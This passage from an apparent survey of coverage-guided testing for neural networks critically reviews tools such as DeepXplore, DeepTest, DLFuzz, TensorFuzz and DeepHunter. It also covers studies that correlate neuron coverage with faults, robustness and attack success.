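They are right about the count, because a single fault can cause most of the failing inputs, as it did for cxxfilt. If the 658 differences in the third run came from more faults than the 734 did, the coverage term would be well worth having.

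Distance from the seed measures how far each image has moved, which doesn't show how much the images vary among themselves. Two identical images at a distance of 280 from their seed would score higher than one brightened and one darkened copy at a distance of 240 each, even though the first two images don't differ at all.

The measure is especially unsuitable here because Pei and colleagues allowed only lighting changes in this experiment. Every generated image was a brighter or darker copy of its seed, so a larger distance only means a larger change in brightness. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel in the first run was about 0.30 without the coverage term and 0.36 with it. Any second goal might have produced this increase, for example by making the search darken an image when brightening it would have caused a disagreement sooner. Grouping the failing images by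 likely cause, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues later did with other networks, would have tested the claim about variety directly.

The timings suggest the same trade-off as the counts. As λ₂ rose from 0.5 to 3, the time to find the first difference increased for all five kinds of input. For example, it rose from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds for digits and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files. Pei and colleagues call 0.5 the best setting, but it was the lowest they tried in this experiment. The ablation is a fairer test of neuron coverage than any total, and it does not prove the claimed benefit.

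### Testing a single network

Later tools mostly do not need several networks. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that steer a car from camera images, all high-ranking entries in a self-driving challenge. It altered driving frames in nine ways, including rain, fog, blur, rotation and changes in brightness. Its guided search applies two random transformations to an image and keeps the result if it raises neuron coverage. The search also records the transformations that raised coverage and tries those first.

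The oracle is metamorphic: rain should not change where the car steers, so a large change counts as an error. Since a range of steering angles is usually safe, Tian and colleagues allow some deviation from the human driver's angle for the original frame:

(human's angle − network's angle for the changed frame)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on the original frames)

With λ at 5, the tool reported an error only when the network called Rambo was wrong by more than about 12.5 degrees, on a scale that ends at 25. The number of errors reported depends heavily on λ. As λ rose from 1 to 10, the number from the guided search fell from 1,148 to 597, and the number from single transformations, with one choice of filter, fell from 23,391 to 3.

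At λ = 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors. They checked these for false alarms, cases where the network's answer was safe.

| Source of the changed images | Reported errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformations | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 |
| Coverage-guided search | 820 | 46 |

Only 13% of the errors came from the search that used neuron coverage. Nearly two-thirds came from Rambo in fog, and these may well have a single cause. The 820 and the 330 are also not comparable, because Tian and colleagues applied a filter to single transformations that they could not apply to the guided search, which combines several. The filter excluded settings that raised a network's average error too much, because a large rotation, for example, can change the correct steering angle.

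With 221 to 864 images, the guided search covered 0.5% to 22% more neurons than 7,000 images with one transformation each. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selecting images by coverage from that of combining transformations.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to alter images, as DeepXplore does, but it tests one network and makes much smaller changes. The changes are chosen to raise the network's confidence in the most likely wrong labels, lower its confidence in the original label and increase the activations of selected neurons. If an altered image increases coverage and remains close to the original, DLFuzz keeps it and changes it further. DLFuzz counts a change in the predicted label as a failure, on the assumption that the alteration is too small for a person to notice.

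Starting from 20 images for each of six networks, DLFuzz produced more than four times as many failing inputs as DeepXplore, with changes to the images that were about 90% smaller on average. It is unclear whether coverage caused this improvement, because the part of the objective that concerns labels can produce adversarial examples by itself, and Guo and colleagues did not report a run without the neuron term.

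They tried four ways of choosing which neurons to activate: those that earlier tests had covered often, those they had covered rarely, those with the largest weights and those close to the activation threshold. All four raised coverage by similar amounts, so the choice apparently doesn't matter much, although choosing neurons that earlier tests had covered often seemed to work slightly better.

### Keeping a queue of inputs

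TensorFuzz and DeepHunter are closer to AFL, because they keep a queue of inputs and change them without using gradients. Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage as the feedback for TensorFuzz, citing a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random images are enough to cover nearly every neuron of a digit classifier. A fuzzer that keeps an input only when it covers a new neuron would keep almost no others after those images.

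TensorFuzz instead records a list of activations for each input and keeps a new input if its list is more than L away from every earlier list. The list often contains only the outputs of the last layer or the layer before it. In the three-neuron network, the failing input E = (0.9, 0.5) has hidden activations of (0.4, 0, 0.4). The closest activations among inputs A, B, C and F are 0.4 away, so TensorFuzz would keep E with L set to 0.3, although E added nothing to k-multisection coverage.

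The tester also defines what counts as a failure in TensorFuzz. One option is a result that is not a number, such as zero divided by zero, which is something like a crash for a neural network. Odena and Goodfellow note that gradients are of little use in finding these results, since there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary output is to one that is not a number. Another option is a disagreement between a network and a quantized copy, which stores its numbers with less precision to save memory. This is differential testing again, but the tester can make the second network from the first.

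*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) queues images in batches because networks process many images at once efficiently. It prefers batches it has rarely used, and makes more attempts at changing images it can still change a good deal. It can change brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, but can shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once. If the network gives a changed image a different label from the original, DeepHunter counts this as an error. The tester can choose among six coverage criteria, and DeepHunter keeps a batch if it raises coverage under the chosen criterion.

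| Tool | Changes to inputs | Use of coverage | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Gradient steps within constraints | Aims at uncovered neurons | Networks disagree |
| DeepTest | Random image transformations | Keeps images that raise neuron coverage | Steering error exceeds a limit |
| DLFuzz | Very small gradient steps | Aims at chosen neurons and keeps images that raise neuron coverage | Label changes |
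| TensorFuzz | Random noise or edits to text | Keeps inputs with unfamiliar activations | Any condition the tester sets |
| DeepHunter | Limited image transformations | Keeps batches that raise one of six criteria | Label changes |

### Are the generated inputs valid?

If a distorted 7 no longer looks like a 7, a network that classifies it as something else hasn't made a mistake. Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off in which small changes to an image rarely cause failures, while large ones cause more failures but also more meaningless images. A tool can therefore report more failing inputs just because it allows larger changes.

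The tools' developers carried out the available checks themselves. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 images that DLFuzz generated and found none whose content had changed. If those images were a random sample, the true share of invalid images would probably be below 1%, but only for changes as small as those DLFuzz makes.

Tian and colleagues found 130 false alarms among their 6,339 errors, about 2%. In the guided search, nearly 6% were false alarms, as one would expect from stacking transformations without a filter. They call their review subjective and approximate. A better check would be to have people label the altered images without seeing the originals.

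The other tools rely more on assumptions. Pei and colleagues do not report that people checked the generated images. DeepHunter limits either the number of pixels that change or the size of the change, and Xie and colleagues assume that this preserves the image's meaning. In the quantization experiment, Odena and Goodfellow let each pixel change by up to 0.4. If the values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel could become 0.4 and a white one 0.6, which would make a digit much fainter. They consider nearly all such images unambiguous, but a tester should look at the images when the changes can be this large.

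An input can also have a clear correct answer and still be unnatural. Tian and colleagues added rain and fog with photo-editing effects, and they acknowledge that the pictures may not match real weather, so a network that fails on them may still handle actual rain. Repairing failures that never occur on the road could take effort away from repairing those that do. Retraining one steering network on some of the fog and rain images cut its mean squared error on the remaining ones from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. This shows that the network can learn to cope with artificial weather, but it is little evidence that the network can cope with real weather.

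### Comparing guided and unguided searches

To find out whether coverage helps, a tester has to run the same search with and without it. Odena and Goodfellow came close to this for their own form of coverage. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation and confirmed that no image in the dataset triggered a numerical error. Their tool, TensorFuzz, found an error in all ten runs, while ten random searches, each of 100,000 samples, found none.

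The quantization experiment gave a similar result. A 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz produced disagreements from 70% of the images it started with. A random search with the same number of changes found no new disagreements.

These results are good evidence that some kind of guidance helps, but they don't support neuron coverage, since TensorFuzz doesn't use it. Odena and Goodfellow describe the random search only briefly, so it is unclear whether it could build up changes over many steps as TensorFuzz does. If it couldn't, some of TensorFuzz's advantage may have come from keeping altered images and changing them further, rather than from using activations to choose which ones to keep.

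Xie and colleagues compared neuron coverage with five other criteria by running DeepHunter for 24 hours with each. Most of the criteria appear in *DeepGauge*, but Xie and colleagues added bottom-k coverage, which counts the neurons that are among the least active in their layer for at least one input. The table gives the number of distinct failing inputs found with each criterion, in thousands.

| Criterion used as guidance | Three small digit networks | Four larger networks | Total |
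|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 14.5 | 5.0 | 19.5 |
| k-multisection coverage | 2.4 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 12.7 | 36.3 | 49.0 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 14.6 | 34.8 | 49.4 |
| Top-k coverage | 10.3 | 39.2 | 49.5 |
| Bottom-k coverage | 16.3 | 37.9 | 54.2 |

Neuron coverage did well on the small networks and very badly on the larger ones. When guided by neuron coverage, DeepHunter found no failing inputs for ResNet-20. Xie and colleagues explain that coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so DeepHunter added nothing more to the queue. Every later image was only one change away from an image already in the queue, and a single change rarely causes a failure under DeepHunter's strict limits.

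This explanation suggests that coverage helps here mainly by keeping the queue growing, so that changes can accumulate. A rule that kept batches at random would do that too, but Xie and colleagues did not include one. Bottom-k coverage found the most failing inputs, which is surprising. The original argument for neuron coverage was that active neurons hold the rules a test exercises, which gives no reason to reward tests for leaving neurons inactive.

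*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes several tools that use neuron coverage to search for failing inputs. One of them, DeepSmartFuzzer, uses a tree search to choose a sequence of changes that maximizes coverage. Another, TestRNN, tests networks that process sequences. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents another tool of this kind.

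He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MCM-DeepFuzz*, combine six coverage criteria with seven image operations and let the tester choose among them. They also measure, on two kinds of network for handwritten digits, how sensitive the criteria are and how that sensitivity depends on the settings and the hidden layers. Sensitivity is useful in a fuzzer because the queue gets no new inputs once a criterion stops responding, as happened with neuron coverage on ResNet-20. But a criterion can respond to every change in an image without indicating which changes will cause the network to make errors.

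## Studies that compare coverage with the faults a test suite finds

The totals from DeepXplore and its successors could not show how much neuron coverage contributed to the search. A researcher can check more simply whether coverage is related to faults, without a search tool, by applying to networks the design that Inozemtseva and Holmes used on Java programs. The researcher draws many test suites from a collection of labelled images and correlates the coverage of each suite with the number of faults or failing inputs it finds.

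The result is usually a rank correlation, either Kendall's τ or Spearman's ρ. When there are no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of suites and d is the difference between a suite's rank for coverage and its rank for faults. Like τ, it runs from −1 to 1.

### Why suite size matters

The table below uses made-up numbers for six test suites.

| Images in suite | Coverage | Faults found |
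|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 6 |
| 100 | 42% | 4 |
| 100 | 44% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 30 |

Over all six suites, ρ is 0.66, but it is −0.5 among the three small suites and also among the three large ones. The overall correlation is positive entirely because larger suites have higher coverage and also find more faults. The same was largely true for some of the Java programs.

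*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) criticizes experiments in the papers that introduced the DeepGauge criteria and surprise coverage. Those experiments added one adversarial example to the test set for every ordinary image, and coverage rose. The papers presented this as a sign that coverage tracks the ability to find errors, but the number of images had also doubled, which could itself have raised coverage.

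Yan and colleagues tested how doubling the size of a test suite affects coverage by itself. They measured the k-multisection coverage of LeNet-5 on 5,000 MNIST test images, then added either the other 5,000 test images or 5,000 adversarial examples.

| Test suite | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 61.53% |
| The same images plus 5,000 adversarial examples | 65.87% |
| The same images plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 68.77% |

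The ordinary images raised coverage more than the adversarial examples did, although LeNet-5 classifies nearly all ordinary digits correctly. This result covers only one network and one criterion, but it shows that the original comparison can't support the conclusion drawn from it.

Comparing test suites of equal size removes the effect of size but, as Chen and colleagues pointed out for ordinary programs, it also removes much of the variation in coverage. Neuron coverage at a low threshold may then vary very little, because a few dozen images can activate almost every neuron. A weak correlation at a fixed size may therefore mean that coverage is unrelated to faults, or only that coverage barely varied.

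### Why adversarial examples can produce a correlation

Even when test suites are the same size, the choice of images can decide the result. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of ordinary images, and altering an image tends to push some neurons outside their usual range whether or not the network misclassifies it. A suite of 100 ordinary images contains about 5 failing inputs. Replacing 50 of the images with adversarial examples raises that number to about 52, because an adversarial example fails by definition. The alterations also raise boundary coverage.

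Across suites with different shares of adversarial examples, coverage and failures would correlate very strongly. But coverage here responds to the alteration and would rise just as much if the network classified every altered image correctly. A fair comparison would include images altered to the same degree that do not fool the network. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, noisy copies raised the k-multisection coverage of ResNet-50 far more than real pictures did, which suggests that such a control matters.

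A criterion such as k-multisection coverage divides a network's possible behaviour into a huge number of small regions. In exploratory experiments for *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout these regions, whereas the available natural inputs were very sparse. They concluded that earlier tools probably found so many failing inputs because the tools searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little.

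If that is right, it also undermines coverage as a measure of adequacy. Testers who rely on code coverage assume that inputs reaching the same part of a program behave alike, so testing one of them is enough. This isn't quite true even of programs, as the `decode` example showed. But if nearly every region of a network contains adversarial examples, a correct answer on one image is very weak evidence that the network handles the other inputs in that region correctly. Li and colleagues' paper is short and they call the work preliminary, so it is more useful for explaining what might go wrong than for measuring how often it does.

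Later evidence fits the explanation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found that coverage correlated positively with misclassified inputs when the test suites contained adversarial examples, but found no significant correlation when the suites contained only natural inputs.

### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

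One of the largest early studies examined robustness, meaning how well a network resists adversarial examples. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from LeNet-1 to the 101-layer ResNet-101. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on its original data plus the adversarial examples from each attack, which produced 75 more networks. The study took more than 6,100 hours of graphics processor time.

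They measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before the network's answer could change, so a higher score indicates a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a lower value is better. To calculate it for a fully connected layer, one adds the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and takes the largest sum. For a simple network, one multiplies the values for all the layers.

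In the three-neuron network from the earlier sections, each hidden neuron has weights of 1 or −1 on both inputs, and their absolute values add up to 2. The output weights of 1, 1 and 0.6 add up to 2.6. The product of the two sums is 5.2, so moving both input numbers by at most 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.052. The real maximum is 0.02, because h₁ and h₂ are never on together. The Lipschitz constant is thus a fairly crude measure even for a tiny network.

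Dong and colleagues computed eight coverage measures for every network on the standard test images and used Kendall's τ to correlate them with robustness. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10. The measures mostly correlated with each other, except for the two based on neuron boundaries, which formed a separate group.

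However, this study kept the test suite the same and varied the network. It found that networks in which the standard images activate more neurons are not more robust, and there was never much reason to expect that they would be. Its results can't show whether a suite with more coverage is better at finding faults.

A network's design also greatly affects its coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* reports neuron coverage of 24% for LeNet-1 and 67% for LeNet-5 on MNIST test images at a threshold of 0.75. On CIFAR-10 at the same threshold, ResNet-18 reached 75% and the deeper ResNet-50 reached 59%. Such differences can easily hide any relationship between coverage and robustness. Dong and colleagues found that GoogLeNet-family networks often showed the opposite correlations from LeNet and VGG networks.

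Their second analysis is more relevant to testers. For each retrained network, they compared the coverage that the adversarial examples had added with the improvement in robustness. If new coverage indicated useful tests, retraining on the examples that added the most coverage should have improved robustness the most. They found no positive relationship for any criterion, and a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. This is a fair reason not to choose retraining data by coverage, but a test suite can reveal a fault without being useful for fixing it.

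### Grouping failing images into faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied a question much closer to the one a tester would ask. They compared different test suites of the same size, used only natural images, and counted faults instead of failing inputs. They estimated the number of faults by applying their clustering method to misclassified images from both the training and test data.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the image network VGG-16 to represent each image as 512 numbers, then add two more, the correct label and the wrong label given by the network under test. UMAP, a method designed to keep similar images close together, compresses these lists. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups and drops images that fit none.

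The number of clusters did not rise consistently with the number of mistakes. LeNet-5 misclassified 9,270 MNIST images, which formed 85 clusters, whereas a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 2,880 images, which formed 187 clusters.

Visual inspection can only show that the images in a cluster look alike, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried to correct the networks' errors by retraining. They took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images and tested it on the remaining 15%, repeating this five times. The original networks had misclassified all of the images in these clusters.

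| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Retraining a network on some of the inputs in a cluster clearly helps it most on the rest of that cluster. This is the closest any of these studies comes to fixing a fault, and it makes the number of clusters a much more credible count of faults.

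The retraining experiment doesn't establish that each cluster has one cause. Suppose a network mistakes some white cats for dogs because of the snow behind them, and others because of the shape of their ears. The images could easily form one cluster, since they look similar and have the same pair of labels. Retraining on most of them would then correct many of the others, even though the mistakes had two causes. A network tends to give similar answers to similar images, so the experiment would probably succeed for any tight group of misclassified images with the same correct label.

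The improvement on other clusters is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from related faults, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest, but retraining by itself also changes the network's answers to some borderline images. A control network retrained without any of the misclassified images would separate the two effects, but the reported results don't include one.

Clustering may miss small faults. HDBSCAN discarded 56 to 213 misclassified test images per network as noise, and the retraining check covered only the largest clusters. An algorithm that looks for dense groups would probably also have discarded the cxxfilt bug that caused only two crashes.

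Networks with deliberately inserted faults, such as the 101 mutants from the dispute over NLC, avoid these problems because the researcher knows what is wrong with each one. But how realistic those faults are depends on the tool that inserts them.

### Coverage compared with the variety of the images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults this way in random test suites of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They drew 60 suites of each size for each of six combinations of network and dataset, which gave them 30 comparisons per criterion, each among suites of the same size.

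They also tested an alternative that doesn't look inside the network at all. Geometric diversity uses VGG-16 to describe each image as a list of features and measures how widely the lists spread out. If V is the matrix with one row per image, then

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to those of the first, the diversity falls to 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of zero. In a preliminary test on sets of 100 images, this measure rose steadily as Aghababaeyan and colleagues included more classes. A simpler measure, based on the standard deviation of the features, usually rose too.

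The table shows how many of the 30 comparisons gave a positive and statistically significant correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
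| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

A measure unrelated to faults would show a significant positive correlation about once in 40 comparisons, so one or two such results out of 30 are very weak evidence. Some of the results also look like noise. On LeNet-1, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation with faults of −0.28 for suites of 100 images and 0.27 for suites of 200, both statistically significant.

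However, a count of significant results can miss a weak but real relationship. With 60 suites, ρ has to be about 0.25 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, the experiment would detect it only about a third of the time, or in about 10 of the 30 comparisons. Neuron coverage had a significant correlation in 2 of them, so its true correlation is probably below 0.2 on average.

On the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network and the LeNet networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing pictures), the correlation with faults averages 0.09 for neuron coverage, 0.17 for top-k coverage and 0.31 for geometric diversity. The correlation for top-k coverage is positive in all 20 comparisons on these networks, though it was −0.16 for suites of 1,000 house-number images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated, which seems slightly too strong for top-k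 coverage.

Geometric diversity is not a strong predictor either. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, its correlation of 0.31 means that the more diverse of two random suites finds more faults about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. The figure for neuron coverage would be about 53%, only slightly better than chance.

Geometric diversity may also have an unfair advantage, because the same network, VGG-16, supplies the features for measuring diversity and for defining the faults. A suite that spreads widely through those features could cover more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for this effect by clustering all the test images, including those that the network under test got right. They checked whether suites that covered more of these general clusters also covered more faults. In eight comparisons on two networks, they found no significant positive correlation.

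That is some reassurance, but it tests the number of clusters a suite reaches, not geometric diversity itself. Defining the faults with features from a different network would be a more direct check, and worth doing because the advantage of diversity appears only after clustering. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the raw number of misclassified images.

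The networks were also rather inaccurate. LeNet-5 classified 87.85% of MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.72% for the copy that Yan and colleagues used. The errors left in a well-trained network may be of a different kind. These limitations are not evidence that neuron coverage works, though, and Usman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own comparison. They found that many structural criteria are insensitive to both the variety of a test suite and its ability to detect defects.

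### More favourable results

Yan and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a wider range of networks. They used ten combinations of network and dataset, for tasks including speech recognition, text classification and steering a car, and also controlled for suite size. They compared coverage with the share of inputs in a suite that fail, and separately with the number of classes the suite contains.

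Both versions of surprise coverage correlated positively with the share of failing inputs but had no clear correlation with the number of classes. The structural criteria all rose with the number of classes but, in suites containing every class, had no positive correlation with the share of failing inputs. These criteria were neuron coverage, top-k coverage, k-multisection coverage and importance-driven coverage, which considers only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions.

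When Yan and colleagues restricted the suites to a tenth of the classes, these four structural criteria did correlate positively with the share of failing inputs. This may be because the mix of classes affects coverage much as suite size does. Pei and colleagues had found that two images of different digits share far fewer active neurons than two images of the same digit, so much of a mixed suite's coverage may reflect which digits are present. Among images of one digit, an image has to be unusual to activate anything new, and unusual images are probably harder to classify.

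This suggests that neuron coverage has a limited use in comparing test suites, or choosing new tests, one class at a time. Yan and colleagues similarly recommend that input-generation tools start from images of a few classes and use structural coverage to guide the search.

Their results on surprise coverage conflict with those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found almost no relationship. One study counted failing inputs and the other counted clusters, which may explain part of the conflict. A suite full of surprising images could contain many failures of one kind, which would fit the finding that surprise coverage doesn't track the number of classes. But the difference in counting can't be the whole explanation, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation with failing inputs either. The studies also used different networks and kinds of data, and surprise coverage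 requires choices, such as which layer to use, that could affect the results.

Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) studied testing without labels in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*. They point out that earlier studies all assumed an oracle, although in practice there often isn't one. They used metamorphic testing instead, as DeepTest did with its artificial rain and fog. In their correlation analysis, some of the neuron coverage criteria were useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is. However, the same criteria were not robust enough in a second analysis, which tested whether they stayed invariant.

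That mixture is awkward for a tester, who usually has one network and one test suite to judge, and needs a criterion that behaves the same way on them as it did in the study. A criterion that works only on average might still help a researcher compare methods across many networks, much as code coverage helps researchers compare fuzzers.

### Faults outside the collection

In most of these experiments, the test suites come from the same datasets as the training data. A random suite of CIFAR-10 images can reveal only the failures that occur on such images, so a correlation measured with it, high or low, is little evidence about the unusual inputs that testers worry about most.

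*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that better criteria would not solve this. High neuron coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned, but it might only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If the training data had no clowns, the network may have no neuron specific to clowns, and a test suite without clowns could still reach full coverage. The argument applies to any criterion that uses the trained network to determine what the tests should cover. It applies less to geometric diversity, which uses features from another network, although that network's training has gaps too.

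Random sampling also provides little evidence about what happens when someone raises coverage on purpose. A random suite with high coverage may contain an unusually wide range of real images, whereas a tool can reach the same coverage by distorting a few. Even a strong correlation among random suites could therefore vanish or reverse once coverage became the goal. *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks* reports that deliberately increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects.

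## Experiments that raise coverage on purpose

Two random test suites differ in many ways besides their coverage, such as which classes they contain and how many unusual images they include. A researcher can remove most of these differences by running the same search twice, on the same network and starting images, and changing only the weight on coverage. Any systematic difference in the resulting inputs then comes from the change in that weight. This is also closer to practice, since a tester who learns that coverage is 60% will usually try to raise it.

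DeepXplore's ablation was a small experiment of this kind, and the coverage term reduced the number of differences found. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger one, with eight networks and 2,095 test suites.

### Spreading activation across a layer

The experiments started from two standard methods for making adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image step by step in the direction that raises the network's loss, and pulls back any pixel that moves more than a set limit from its original value. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, with no fixed limit on the change.

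To both attacks they added a term, called a regularizer, that rewards even activation. With it, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes

size of the change + α × (attack loss) + λ × Σ D(activations of a layer, uniform distribution)

The attack loss is low when the network's answer is wrong. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The sum runs over the layers the researchers target. A larger λ puts more weight on evenness. The researchers tried λ = 0 and powers of ten from 1 to 100,000.

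In the three-neuron network from the earlier sections, input A = (1, 0) gives activations of (1, 0, 0). With activations scaled to sum to 1, D is ln 3, or 1.10. The failing input E = (0.9, 0.5) gives more even activations, (0.4, 0, 0.4), and D falls to 0.41. E therefore scores better than A under the regularizer. But the input (0.6, 0.5), which gives (0.1, 0, 0.1), has the same D as E, and the network handles it correctly.

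Six of the eight networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images, and two steered a car. The eight networks had between 478 and 563,210 neurons each. Each test suite began as 100 images, with the same number from each class.

The regularizer raised coverage only slightly. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered about 23% of neurons, averaged over the eight networks, and the regularizer added about four percentage points. In DenseNet121, the largest network, average coverage rose from 12.9% to 13.8%. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, coverage fell in one of the driving networks.

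### Effects on failures, naturalness and predicted classes

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured defects found by the share of attacks that succeeded. The average success rate was 65% with λ at 0 and 53% with λ at 1. It kept falling with each increase in λ, reaching 35% at 100,000.

They then correlated coverage with three outcomes, separately for each network, attack and threshold. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

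| Outcome | How they measured it | Strong correlations in favour of coverage | Correlations against coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two scores from research on image generation | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of predictions | Evenness of the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

"Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?" concludes that raising neuron coverage leads to fewer defects found, less natural images and more biased predictions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

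Most of the correlations between coverage and defects are weak, and their signs vary. At thresholds above zero, the averages over the networks lie between −0.08 and 0.09. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a digit network with ten hidden layers had correlations of about 0.75 at two thresholds, while a similar one with five had correlations of about −0.2. ResNet56 is the main exception to the negative conclusion. At every threshold above zero, its correlation between coverage and attack success was positive, ranging from 0.21 to 0.59. The strongest negative correlation, −0.83, comes from DenseNet121 at a threshold of zero, where the regularizer never raised coverage by more than 0.06% of its original value.

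These correlations also combine test suites that differ in more than the weight on coverage, including how far PGD could change each pixel. A looser limit on pixel changes makes attacks easier and may also change coverage. The fall from 65% to 35% is more direct evidence because it tracks changes in the regularizer's weight.

Even that fall could have come from giving the attack a second goal, which usually makes it do worse at the first, rather than from some harmful property of coverage. A term that rewarded making the image bluer might have lowered the success rate too, but Harel-Canada and colleagues did not run such a control. Still, if inactive neurons held untested faults, activating them should have offset some of the loss, and in most of the networks there is little sign that it did.

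The evidence on naturalness is stronger. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), one of the two scores, compares the features that a separate image network finds in two sets of pictures. A high value means the altered pictures look unlike the originals. The other, the Inception Score, is higher when each picture clearly belongs to one class and the set contains many classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues left out the digits, for which these scores make little sense.

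They write that raising coverage invariably raises FID, but their table shows a positive correlation in 24 of 32 cases. Six of those correlations are strong, and none of the negative ones are. In one pair of test suites, the suite with 29% coverage had an FID of 0.10, and the suite with 33% coverage had an FID of 2.96.

To measure balance, they took the entropy of the predicted classes and divided it by its maximum:

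balance = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln(number of classes)

Here pₖ is the share of images that the network puts in class k. The result is 1 if the network predicts every class equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. The correlations do not show that coverage makes predictions more biased. Of the 60 that could be calculated, 39 were zero or positive, and the average correlation was slightly positive at every threshold under both attacks.

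This outcome also depends on how often the attacks succeed. The suites start out balanced, and a failed attack usually leaves the prediction unchanged, so weaker attacks tend to preserve balance. For the digit network with ten hidden layers, the Carlini–Wagner correlations with attack success at the first three thresholds were −0.67, 0.76 and 0.75, and those with balance were 0.77, −0.70 and −0.76. The two sets of correlations are similar in size and opposite in sign, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

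A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence of bias. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how many neurons ordinary images of each digit activate and found that eights tended to activate the most. They predicted that raising coverage would push other digits towards being classified as eights. When they altered a balanced set of 300 digit images, coverage rose by about 40% and the network classified 45% of the altered images as eights. Adding features of the digit that activates the most neurons was an easy way to raise coverage. The experiment used only one test suite on one network, but the result matched their prediction.

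### One way of raising coverage

Neuron coverage is measured over a whole test suite, but the regularizer, as its formula is written, acts on each image separately. In the three-neuron network, inputs A, B and C together reach full coverage, though each activates only one neuron. The regularizer would push each input towards activating all three neurons, which no valid input can do because h₁ and h₂ are never active together. Some of the unnatural images may therefore result from pushing each image to activate more neurons than full coverage requires.

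DeepXplore aims at one uncovered neuron at a time, so it avoids this problem. Harel-Canada and colleagues repeated their analysis on suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest. They found no strong correlation in favour of coverage for DeepXplore and only one, with balance, for DeepTest. They also found that both tools had turned many driving scenes into completely white images that kept their original steering angles. These findings make it less likely that the regularizer alone explains the poor results. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of a search, though they don't call it useless.

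### Coverage-guided search against gradient-based search

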